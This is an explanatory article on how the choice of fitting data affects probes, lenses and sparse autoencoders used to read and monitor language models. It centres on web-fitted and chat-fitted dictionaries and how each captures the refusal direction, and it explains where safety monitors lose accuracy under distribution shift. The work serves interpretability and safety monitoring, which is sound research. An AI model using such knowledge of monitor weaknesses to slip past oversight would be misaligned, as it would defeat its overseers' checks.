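# How the choice of fitting data shapes probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries

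## Probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries, and how each is fitted to data

Probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries are tools for reading the internal state of a language model, the numbers it computes on the way from an input text to a prediction. A probe is a small classifier, usually a linear one, that predicts a labelled property from those numbers, such as whether a request asks for help with a cyberattack. A lens converts them into a ranked list of vocabulary items. A sparse dictionary, usually built with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), rewrites them as a sum of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers use these tools to study how models work, and developers use some of them to monitor models in service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes work behind the cyber-misuse probes that Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of Gemini.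 Such monitors are appealing partly because they add very little computation, since the model computes its internal numbers anyway.

Almost all probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries must be fitted to data before they can be used. Researchers choose a body of text, run the model on it, record the model's internal activations and fit the tool to them. The text is called the fitting corpus, or in some papers the calibration corpus. The choice of corpus affects which features a tool finds, its output for a given input, and how well it works on other material, such as chat logs or the records of AI agents.

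### Activations, the residual stream and the unembedding

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Most current models are transformers, which process the text through a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it:

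$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector that enters layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ is what the layer adds. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. It has $d$ coordinates, where $d$ ranges from several hundred in small models to many thousands in large ones.

The residual stream encodes little more than the identity of the current token at the first layer and holds the model's prediction at the last. The model extracts this prediction by multiplying the final vector by the unembedding $W_U$, a fixed matrix with one row per vocabulary token. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Vectors in the layers between have no such ready-made translation, so probes, lenses and sparse dictionaries are used to supply one.

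Developers first train a model solely to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Further training to act as an assistant turns it into a chat model. Vicuna 13B, for example, is a chat model made from the base model LLaMA 13B. Both models in such a pair have activations of the same size at the same layers, so a tool fitted on one will run on the other, but whether it still works has to be tested. Chat models also take input with special control tokens around each turn of a conversation, and ordinary web text contains almost none of these tokens.

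### Probes

To fit a probe, a researcher collects $N$ texts with labels, $y_i = 1$ for a positive example (say, a harmful request) and $y_i = 0$ for a negative one, and records an activation $h_i$ for each. Logistic regression then looks for a weight vector $w$ and an offset $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big], \qquad p_i = \sigma(w\cdot h_i + b)$$

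The product $w \cdot h_i$ is the score, which measures how far the activation lies along the direction $w$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ converts the score to a probability $p_i$. The loss is small when $p_i$ is near 1 for positives and near 0 for negatives. A real prompt has many tokens, each with its own activation, and the simplest probe of Kramár and colleagues averages the score over all of them.

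There is a cheaper recipe that needs no optimisation. Take the average activation of the positives, $\mu^+$, and that of the negatives, $\mu^-$, and use the difference of means as the direction:

$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

Logistic regression and the difference of means can find different directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression uses every training example to find a separating direction, so it can do better where the class averages are a poor guide. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case that favours the difference of means. In this case, the model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another that is not at right angles to it, and the unrelated feature varies freely in the training statements. Logistic regression tilts its direction away from truth to cancel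 the interference, while the difference of means still points at truth. In experiments on LLaMA-2 models, the difference of means classified about as well as the alternatives, and its directions had more causal influence on the models' outputs.

### Lenses

The oldest lens, the logit lens, needs no fitting. Proposed by the blogger nostalgebraist in 2020, it takes an intermediate activation, applies the model's final normalisation step and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as though the remaining layers did nothing. It works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models, because layers differ in the directions they use for the same information. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that on BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top word was often just the input token in more than half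 of the layers.

Their remedy, the tuned lens, inserts a learned correction for each layer. A $d \times d$ matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$ translate the activation into the form the unembedding expects, and the logit lens does the rest. The fitting objective is

$$\min_{A_\ell,\,b_\ell}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_x \,\|\, q_{\ell,x})\big], \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

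$D$ is the fitting corpus, $x$ is a stretch of text from it, $p_x$ is the model's final next-token distribution, $q_{\ell,x}$ is the lens's next-token distribution at layer $\ell$, and $v$ ranges over the vocabulary. The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they diverge. The target is the model's own final output, so fitting the lens needs no human labels. Belrose and colleagues used 250 training steps of $2^{18}$ tokens each, or about 65 million tokens. Where possible, they took the text from the model's own pretraining validation set.

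The Jacobian lens starts from influence instead of prediction. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Nudge the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, and the final-layer vector shifts at that position and at later ones. For small nudges the shift is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The lens averages these matrices:

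$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\Big[\,\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\Big]$$

The expectation is over the prompts in the corpus, the source position $t$ and every position $t'$ from $t$ to the end of the prompt. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this average matrix and then proceeds like the logit lens, which gives the token probabilities

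$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

where norm is the model's final normalisation. Fitting consists of computing derivatives and averaging them, with no loss to minimise. The default corpus is small, with 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens that resemble pretraining text.

The Anthropic researchers used an average to isolate the model's general readiness to produce a word. A derivative from a single prompt mixes that readiness with whatever the model is doing with the word in that prompt. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that averaging suppresses effects that differ from context to context, so the effects that remain depend on the contexts in the corpus. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, changed only the corpus and got different top tokens from the same activation.

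The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens give different readings even on similar text, because their objectives differ. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worse than the plain logit lens through most of the network. But the Jacobian lens was best at recovering unspoken intermediate steps, such as the middle link in a two-step factual question, and the tuned lens was worst.

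### Sparse autoencoders

Work on sparse dictionaries begins from a guess about how models store information: that a model represents far more concepts than it has coordinates, each as a direction, with only a few in play at any token. An SAE tries to recover those directions without labels. In the basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat h = W_D z + b_D$$

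$$\min\ \mathbb{E}_{h\sim D}\big[\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1\,\big]$$

The encoder, with weights $W_E$ and offsets $b_E$, turns the activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of strengths, using ReLU to set negative values to zero. The decoder, with weights $W_D$ and offsets $b_D$, computes an approximation $\hat h$ of $h$ from $z$. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction of one feature (called a latent in some papers), and the matching entry of $z$ is that feature's activation strength. The objective is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty equal to the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

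In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. Later designs vary this rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compare five variants, all of which keep the reconstruction term.

The reconstruction error term explains much of what a dictionary learns. The number of entries is fixed, so fitting favors those that remove the most error over the whole corpus. A direction that matters for one token in ten million removes almost none, which is why rare concepts often get no feature. Scaling up helps only partly. Gao and colleagues fitted 16 million features to GPT-4 activations on 40 billion tokens, and 7 percent of the features were dead even with measures to prevent this. In smaller tests without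 those measures, the share reached 90 percent. They counted a feature as dead if it did not activate for 10 million tokens, so whether a feature is dead depends on the text as well as the feature.

### Four uses of data

Every objective above contains an average over $D$. For the difference of means and the Jacobian lens, the result is the average, and in the other cases it is whatever minimises the average. More tokens from the same corpus make the estimate less noisy, but the value it approaches is specific to that corpus. The corpus is therefore part of the tool's definition, along with the model and the layer, so "the SAE for layer 13" is an incomplete description.

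Fitting is only one of four jobs that data does in a working monitor, and papers do not always keep them apart.

After fitting, researchers still have to choose which features, layers or types of probe to use, and this takes labelled data even when the fitting did not. An SAE, for example, has thousands of unnamed features, and someone who wants to detect harmful requests has to find the relevant ones. Karvonen and colleagues compare each feature's average strength on positive and negative examples, keep the $k$ most relevant features, and train a small probe on those alone. With a different labelled set, they could end up with different features from the same dictionary. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) uses separate data for fitting and choosing, computing its difference of means from the training split only and choosing between trained probes by their performance on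 a validation split.

A monitor also needs a threshold, the score at which it raises an alarm, which is chosen using separate data called the threshold set. Kramár and colleagues pick the value that minimises a weighted sum of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms from ordinary harmless prompts. A suitable threshold depends on how harmless text scores, and those scores can shift when the text changes, even if the probe's direction is still good.

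Data is also needed for evaluation. Testing a tool on data from the same source as the fitting corpus can show only that it works on similar data. A monitor has to work on deployment traffic, the inputs and outputs it processes in actual use, and any difference between that traffic and the fitting data is a distribution shift. Kramár and colleagues included such shifts in their design. Their three splits share no prompts, all their test sets differ in distribution from the training and validation data, and some kinds of input, such as very long prompts and jailbreaks, occur only in the test sets.

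### Measures

The most common measure for probes and other detectors is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1.0 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. Because AUROC involves no threshold, it is convenient for comparing probes but does not fully describe a monitor.

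The false positive rate, the share of harmless examples on which the monitor raises an alarm, depends on a threshold. It should be reported with the detection rate, the share of harmful examples that the monitor catches. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless prompts score 0, the other five score 10, and every harmful prompt scores 5. AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch the harmful prompts has a false positive rate of at least 5 percent, or 50,000 false alarms per million harmless requests. Any threshold high enough to avoid those alarms misses every harmful prompt.

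SAEs have their own pair of measures. The average number of active features, or L0, is the mean count of nonzero entries in $z$ per activation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes it as an expectation over a dataset, and so it can change when the text does. Explained variance measures reconstruction. In the form that *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives,

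$$\text{explained variance} = 1-\frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(h_j-\hat h_j)}{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(h_j)}$$

where $j$ runs over the coordinates of the activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 100 percent, and always answering with the average activation scores 0. The two measures go together because reconstruction gets easier as more features may be active. Neither says whether the features mean anything: Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation with one active feature each and teach nobody anything.

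Many papers also report loss recovered, the share of the model's predictive ability that remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation, on a scale where replacing it with zeros counts as 0 percent. Using zeros harms predictions so much that even a flawed reconstruction can score high. The largest SAE of Gao and colleagues scored 98.2 percent, but GPT-4 running on its reconstructions predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

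### A worked example: concept and format

A model with two-coordinate activations can show how the fitting data shapes a probe. The first coordinate is +1 when the concept of interest is present and −1 when it is absent. The second encodes the text's format and is +2 for a chat message and −2 for a web page. In the fitting data, the two coordinates always have the same sign, because whoever assembled it took all the positive examples from chat and all the negative ones from the web.

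The positives then average (1, 2) and the negatives average (−1, −2), so the difference of means points along (1, 2). An activation's score is its concept coordinate plus twice its format coordinate.

| Concept | Format | In the fitting data? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +2 | yes | 5 |
| −1 | −2 | yes | −5 |
| +1 | −2 | no | −3 |
| −1 | +2 | no | 3 |

On the fitting data, and on any held-out sample from the same source, AUROC is 1.0. If format then becomes independent of the concept, with all four rows equally common, positives score 5 or −3 and negatives score 3 or −5. The positive scores higher in three of the four possible positive-negative pairs and lower in one (−3 against 3), so AUROC falls to 0.75. For a monitor with its threshold at zero, the detection rate drops from 100% to 50% and the false positive rate rises from 0% to 50%, so its alarms carry no information about the concept.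 The concept coordinate is still as readable as before, and a probe along (1, 0) would have had an AUROC of 1.0 on both datasets, but nothing in the fitting data favours that probe.

Partly repairing the corpus can fail to improve a difference-of-means probe. If format agrees with the concept in a share $p$ of the fitting examples in each class, the difference of means points along $(1,\ 4p-2)$, and AUROC on the independent data stays at 0.75 until $p$ drops below 62.5 percent. Logistic regression is easier to correct here. On perfectly separable data, without a penalty on the weights, it converges to the separator with the widest margin, which is the concept direction once the fitting data contains a few counterexamples of each kind. With no counterexamples, it converges to $(1, 2)$, the same direction as the difference of means.

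An SAE has the same problem, even though it uses no labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that if two features always occur together in the activation data, a reconstruction objective cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. In the toy model, a dictionary with one feature along (1, 2) and one along (−1, −2) reconstructs the fitting data perfectly with a single active feature per activation. Its closest reconstruction of the unfamiliar activation (1, −2) is (−0.6, −1.2), which gives the concept the wrong sign. Over the four equally common rows, the dictionary explains 68 percent of the variance, and the average number of active features is still one.

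Such pairings also occur unplanned in real datasets. Marks and Tegmark compared simple statements about cities ("The city of Paris is in France") with their negations. Truth correlated at 0.85 with the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the plain statements, but at −0.63 for the negated ones, because "France" is still the most likely continuation of "The city of Paris is not in". A probe fitted only on the plain statements could therefore appear to detect truth while tracking how likely the text is, or how closely the city and country are associated. Marks and Tegmark expected a probe fitted on both sets to generalise better, even though adding "not" to the statements introduces no new facts.

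## One chat model, two dictionaries: web text against chat logs

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compares two SAEs that differ only in their fitting text. Both were fitted to the residual stream at layer 13 of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a chat model with 24 layers and about half a billion parameters. Each has 32,768 features and was fitted on 400 million tokens. The first, called the "web dictionary" below, used the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, papers, code and books. The second, the "chat dictionary", used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public set of one million conversations between people and various chat models.

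Raw web pages contain almost no control tokens, which would have muddied the comparison. To give both dictionaries plenty of them, Kissane and colleagues formatted every Pile document as a user's message, followed by the marker that opens the assistant's turn but no answer. They formatted the LMSYS conversations the same way, with the assistant's answers included. In the Pile version, though, the "user" nearly always supplies an article or a piece of code and rarely asks for anything.

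### Average quality on both kinds of text

The first comparison used the standard measures, averaged over 20 random examples of 2,048 tokens from each corpus. Added loss, in the last column, is how much the model's prediction error rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation.

| Dictionary | Test text | Active features (L0) | Explained variance | Loss recovered | Added loss |
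|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 57 | 81.2% | 96.2% | 0.390 |
| Web | Chat | 75 | 75.4% | 95.1% | 0.502 |
| Chat | Web | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |
| Web | Web | 63 | 80.8% | 97.1% | 0.280 |

Each dictionary does better on the kind of text it was fitted on. On chat, the web dictionary uses about a third more features per token and still leaves about 30 percent more of the variance unexplained. On web text, the chat dictionary's added loss is more than twice that of the web dictionary. These differences look minor when measured by loss recovered, because its baseline is lenient. Every value lies between 93 and 98 percent.

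The web dictionary explains three quarters of the variance on chat, but the figures in this table are averages over every token of ordinary conversations. A concept that matters for safety may affect only a few of those tokens, so the dictionary could miss it and still have a high average.

### The refusal direction as a test

Kissane and colleagues chose refusal as their test concept because they could measure its direction without a dictionary and then check the dictionaries against it. Andy Arditi and colleagues had reported in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations largely controls whether the model declines a request. For Qwen, Kissane and colleagues computed this direction, $r$, as the difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless instructions, using 64 pairs. They took the activations from the last token of each formatted prompt, where the model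 is about to begin its answer.

To see how much of $r$ a dictionary preserves, pass each activation through the SAE and repeat the calculation with the reconstructions $\hat h$. Since $\hat h = W_D z + b_D$, the offset $b_D$ cancels in the subtraction:

$$\hat r = W_D\big(\bar z^{\,\text{harm}} - \bar z^{\,\text{safe}}\big) = \sum_j \Delta_j\, d_j$$

Here $d_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, scaled to length 1, and $\Delta_j$ is the feature's average strength on harmful instructions minus its average strength on harmless ones. The reconstructed direction is a weighted sum of feature directions.

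The chat dictionary reproduced the refusal direction much more faithfully than the web dictionary. Its $\hat r$ was clearly closer to $r$ in direction, as measured by cosine similarity, and had a clearly lower relative error, which also counts differences in length. The chat dictionary used fewer active features on chat text, so a looser sparsity setting cannot explain the result.

Another SAE, fitted only on the users' instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M without the assistant's answers, also reconstructed $r$ better than the web dictionary did. The instructions total only 100 million tokens, a quarter of what the web dictionary had, so in this case the kind of text mattered more than the amount.

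Besides reconstructing a direction accurately, a useful dictionary should explain it with a handful of features that a person can read. The next test therefore measured how many features each dictionary needs. The researchers ranked the features by the absolute size of $\Delta_j$, kept the top $k$, and used linear regression to find the weighted sum of those features closest to $r$. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to approximate $r$ better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

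That figure depends somewhat on the ranking. The $k$ features with the largest $\Delta_j$ may not be the best $k$ for rebuilding $r$, so a better search might have found a smaller set in the web dictionary. But for $k = 1$, Kissane and colleagues also compared every feature's direction with $r$ directly. The closest feature in the chat dictionary was far closer to $r$ than any in the web dictionary. Because this comparison ignores activation strengths, it rules out the possibility that the web dictionary contains a good refusal direction that merely fails to activate on chat.

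### The top three features of each dictionary

The same ranking shows which features account for the difference between harmful and harmless requests. To interpret each feature, the researchers looked at the passages that activated it most strongly in about 4 million tokens of LMSYS text.

| Dictionary | Feature | $\Delta_j$ | Where it activates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 25840 | 1.55 | Control tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal |
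| Chat | 16770 | 0.92 | The same position, often after requests with sexual content |
| Chat | 11816 | −0.79 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |
| Web | 9542 | 1.18 | Control tokens, but often at the end of an assistant's answer |
| Web | 26531 | 0.99 | Line breaks and some control tokens, often in text about chemistry |
| Web | 12276 | −0.84 | Control tokens at the end of a harmless instruction |

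The chat dictionary's three features amount to a short explanation of the refusal direction. Two mark the end of a harmful request, and one marks the end of a harmless request. The web dictionary has a similar feature for harmless instructions, which makes sense because its corpus was millions of harmless documents formatted as instructions. The web dictionary's two positive features are harder to connect with refusal. The formatted prompt ends in a line break, which may partly explain why a line-break feature ranks so high.

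The researchers treat feature 25271 as the web dictionary's best match for refusal. It activates on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists", and they describe it as a coarse "referring to harm" feature. It would presumably respond to a history essay about a bombing as well as to a request for help with one, so a monitor built on it would need another way to distinguish the two.

These readings are informal. Kissane and colleagues call their inspection shallow, and they knew which dictionary each feature came from. But a steering test supports the same conclusion. Intervening on the chat dictionary's best feature changed the model's refusals more than intervening on the web dictionary's.

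### Chat text on the base model

Chat models learn to refuse during the training that follows the base stage, so a dictionary might need to be fitted on the chat model's activations to find a refusal feature, and this might matter more than the choice of text. To test this, the researchers fitted two more SAEs to the base model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, one on each corpus, with the same tokens, settings and chat formatting as before. On the kind of text each was fitted on, the chat SAE explained 80.1 percent of the variance with 54 active features, and the web SAE explained 79.3 percent with 56, much like the originals.

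They then used each SAE to reconstruct the chat model's refusal direction, $r$. The SAE trained on a different model's activations on chat logs reconstructed $r$ more faithfully than the SAE trained on the chat model's activations on web text, and its best single feature was closer to $r$.

So the corpus mattered more than the model version, at least for this direction. This fits earlier work by the same group, which found that SAEs usually transfer from base to chat models when the text stays the same. One possible explanation is that the base model already distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones when it reads a conversation, and chat training teaches it to use that distinction to decide when to refuse. If so, the distinction would show up in both models when they read chat logs but not when they read web pages.

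### Frequency and limited capacity

Kissane and colleagues suggest that the web dictionary fails because instructions to do harmful things are rare in the Pile, although text about harmful things is common. A dictionary with about 32,000 entries would therefore gain little by using one of them for such instructions.

A feature's value to the fitting objective is roughly how often its concept occurs multiplied by the error the feature removes each time. Suppose a nearly finished dictionary has room for two more features and there are four candidates. All the numbers here are invented.

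| Candidate feature | Error saved per occurrence | Per million web tokens | Total saved, web | Per million chat tokens | Total saved, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical notation | 2 | 400 | 800 | 50 | 100 |
| Dangerous subject matter | 3 | 200 | 600 | 300 | 900 |
| Legal boilerplate | 2 | 250 | 500 | 20 | 40 |
| End of a harmful request | 10 | 2 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |

On web text, the dictionary's two places go to chemical notation and dangerous subject matter. The end of a harmful request ranks last, even though it saves the most error per occurrence, and it would have to be more than thirty times as frequent to get a place. On chat text, the end of a harmful request ranks first. The model and the size of each concept in its activations are the same in both cases. A coarse feature for dangerous subjects gets a place in both dictionaries, and the web dictionary has to use it for harmful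 requests as well.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, give this reasoning a formal shape. Let concept $i$ be present on a share $p_i$ of tokens, let $n_i$ be the number of dictionary entries that represent it, and let $L_i(n_i)$ be the loss that remains on it each time it occurs. Fitting a dictionary with $N$ entries then becomes an allocation problem:

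$$\min_{n_1, n_2, \dots}\ \sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i n_i = N$$

In the simplest case, every concept is either present at a fixed strength or absent. Each occurrence of a concept adds 1 to the loss if the dictionary has no entry for it, and only the sparsity penalty $\lambda$ if it has one. An entry for concept $i$ therefore lowers the expected loss by $p_i(1-\lambda)$, where $p_i$ is the probability that the concept occurs, and the best solution gives one entry to each of the $N$ most frequent concepts. The corpus affects this solution only through the $p_i$. The model assumes that concepts lie at right angles to one another and that no entry represents more than one, and Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that real SAEs violate both assumptions.

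Measurements on a much larger model are consistent with the frequency account. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic fitted dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features to Claude 3 Sonnet and checked whether each had a feature for particular chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Frequently mentioned concepts almost always had one, and rare ones did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50 percent chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of features that were not dead. For instance, Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary.

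If the same rule held for the Qwen dictionaries, which is a considerable extrapolation, the cut-off with 32,768 features would be about one occurrence in 33,000 tokens. A concept at that frequency occurs about 12,000 times in 400 million tokens. A fitting corpus could then contain thousands of examples of a concept that a monitor needs and still not produce a feature for it.

The Claude measurements did not show whether features were missing because of the dictionary or because Sonnet had barely learned the concepts. The fitting corpus closely resembled Sonnet's training text, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The Qwen experiment separates the two explanations because it uses the same model throughout. The researchers measured the refusal direction in that model, so the model contains it, yet only the chat dictionary has a good feature for it.

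### Whether a wider dictionary would be enough

If the problem is too few entries, one very wide dictionary fitted on varied text might serve every purpose. Kissane and colleagues mention this possibility but leave it for future work. They had hoped that researchers could train an SAE once and reuse it for any task, but wrote that their results made this look much less likely.

There is some support for the wide approach. In the Claude dictionaries, the cut-off frequency fell as the number of live features rose. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also used a web-style dictionary on chat, to study models that start to misbehave broadly after further training on a narrow set of bad examples. Its SAE has 2.1 million features, 64 times as many as the Qwen dictionaries, and was fitted on 136 billion tokens of pretraining documents, 340 times as many as theirs, with activations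 from the GPT-4o base model. The researchers then applied it to conversations with chat-trained versions. This is good evidence that a wide dictionary fitted on general text can be useful on chat, but it doesn't show that such a dictionary would match a chat-fitted one of the same size.

But the required dictionary size grows quickly as concepts get rarer. By the rule from Claude, a dictionary needs about 10 million live features to include a concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens, some 300 times the width of the Qwen dictionaries. Its total width would have to be larger still, since only about 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest dictionary were alive. If an SAE needs a certain number of examples to learn each feature, the fitting data also has to grow roughly in proportion.

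Additional entries do not always go to new concepts, either. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a large public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, finds that wider dictionaries reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. But it also notes feature splitting, in which one feature of a narrow dictionary becomes several more specialised features in a wider one. In the Claude dictionaries, a single San Francisco feature at 1 million entries became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. According to *Gemma Scope*, the sparsity penalty is a likely cause, because using one entry for a frequent combination of concepts reduces the number of active features. Such an entry therefore competes with entries for concepts that the dictionary lacks.

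Michaud and colleagues worked out how bad this could get. Some concepts are continuous, like a position on a circle, and an SAE can keep lowering its loss on them by covering the circle with more and more entries, each active on a shorter arc. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$ and that the loss on a single concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ entries. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of concepts that get at least one entry grows in step with the width $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, that number grows only as

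$$D(N) \propto N^{\frac{1+\beta}{1+\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a tenfold wider dictionary would cover only about 5.4 times as many concepts. In one of their simulations, a single very common continuous concept took up so many features that a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts.

It is unclear whether real dictionaries behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for a language model. Michaud and colleagues also found that when points varied in their distance from the centre as well as in angle, their SAEs stopped adding entries early, which avoided the problem. Greater width will therefore probably help with rare concepts, but at an uncertain rate. Changing the corpus is a far more efficient way to move a particular concept up the ranking.

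### Whether a corpus can be too narrow

The same reasoning suggests that a corpus can also be too narrow. A dictionary of 32,768 features fitted only on refused requests would have fewer distinct concepts to represent. Once each concept has a feature, the remaining features can reduce the loss only by dividing those concepts further. Narrowing the corpus at a fixed width should therefore encourage feature splitting, much as widening the dictionary does on a fixed corpus. A general feature for harmful requests might split into separate features for weapons, fraud, drugs and so on, and a monitor that used only one of them would miss the other kinds of request.

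The chat dictionary may already show a trace of this. Features 25840 and 16770 both activate at the end of harmful requests, and the second leans towards sexual content. It is hard to tell from only two features and an informal reading. One way to limit the effect would be to use a smaller dictionary for a narrower corpus.

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) argues, on the same grounds of limited capacity, that interpretability work should move to single-domain dictionaries. Its SAEs, fitted on medical text, had more specific and interpretable features than the medicine-related ones in the public Gemma dictionaries. It concludes that a domain SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features its domain requires. But medicine is a very large domain that includes anatomy, drugs, statistics and its own prose styles, so this result does not rule out problems in a domain as narrow as refused requests.

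A dictionary fitted to narrow data also performs poorly on other text. In the Qwen experiment, the chat dictionary's added loss on web text was 0.616, against 0.280 for the web dictionary. People often paste articles, contracts and code into chats, so a monitor that reads those conversations needs a dictionary that handles both kinds of text.

### Limits of the experiment and tests on larger models

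Kissane and colleagues presented their work as an interim report, and it has clear gaps. They studied one very small model and fitted one SAE per corpus, without varying the sparsity penalty or the random seed, although two SAEs fitted on the same text also differ. They used the standard ReLU design, which many researchers had already replaced with TopK or JumpReLU, a variant that learns a separate activation threshold for each feature. The answers in LMSYS-Chat-1M come from many models, and Kissane and colleagues suspect that answers from Qwen itself would have worked better. The choice of target also favours chat logs, because refusal is a chat behaviour. A test on legal terminology, for example, might well have favoured web text.

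The gap on the refusal direction is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but further experiments were needed to show whether the result holds for bigger models and newer designs. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran one in 2025 on Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model about 18 times the size of Qwen 1.5 0.5B. The existing JumpReLU dictionaries for this model had the same weakness as the web dictionary, because they were fitted on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, with no answers from the model. The researchers used chat data either to fit new dictionaries from scratch or to continue training the old ones. Both approaches made the dictionaries better at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and neither was systematically better than the other. The researchers recommend starting with a dictionary fitted on pretraining text and finetuning it on some chat data, which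 takes less compute.

Chat data closed only about half of the gap between the SAEs and an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations. Probes fitted on the SAEs' reconstructions also fell short on unfamiliar prompts, by 0.048 with the original dictionaries and by 0.039 with the finetuned ones, so finetuning did not recover most of the lost information. Smith and colleagues list several possible causes, including that harmful intent may not be a single concept in the model. In that case, no choice of corpus would give a dictionary one clean feature for it.

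Other work on models of several billion parameters is broadly consistent with the Qwen result. The interpretability company Goodfire reports in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* that it tried various combinations of datasets on Llama-3-8B and chose LMSYS-Chat-1M because it gave the most effective features for chat. Dictionaries fitted on base models can still be useful for studying refusal. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found refusal-related features in public dictionaries of this kind for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though they worked with sets of about 20 features and suggest fitting on chat-model activations in future.

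Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Breaking the Block*, which covers seven chat models from the Llama and Qwen families. They fitted ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on about 41 million tokens from either the Pile or a mixture of chat datasets. In both cases they joined the texts end to end and cut them into blocks of 2,048 tokens. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GPT-4o judged that 7.0 percent of the features learned from the Pile had a clear pattern with few or no exceptions, compared with 10.2 percent of those learned from chat data.

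Training on the chat corpus helped most on control tokens. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it cut the reconstruction error on those tokens about thirteenfold with a ReLU SAE and about seventeenfold with a JumpReLU SAE. Over all tokens the gain was much smaller, about 15 percent for a ReLU SAE on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The web text in this study seems to have had no chat wrapper, unlike the web text in the Qwen 1.5 experiment, so much of the gap on control tokens may be due to how rarely they appeared in the Pile dictionaries' training data. All the reconstruction tests also used chat data, which favors the chat dictionaries.

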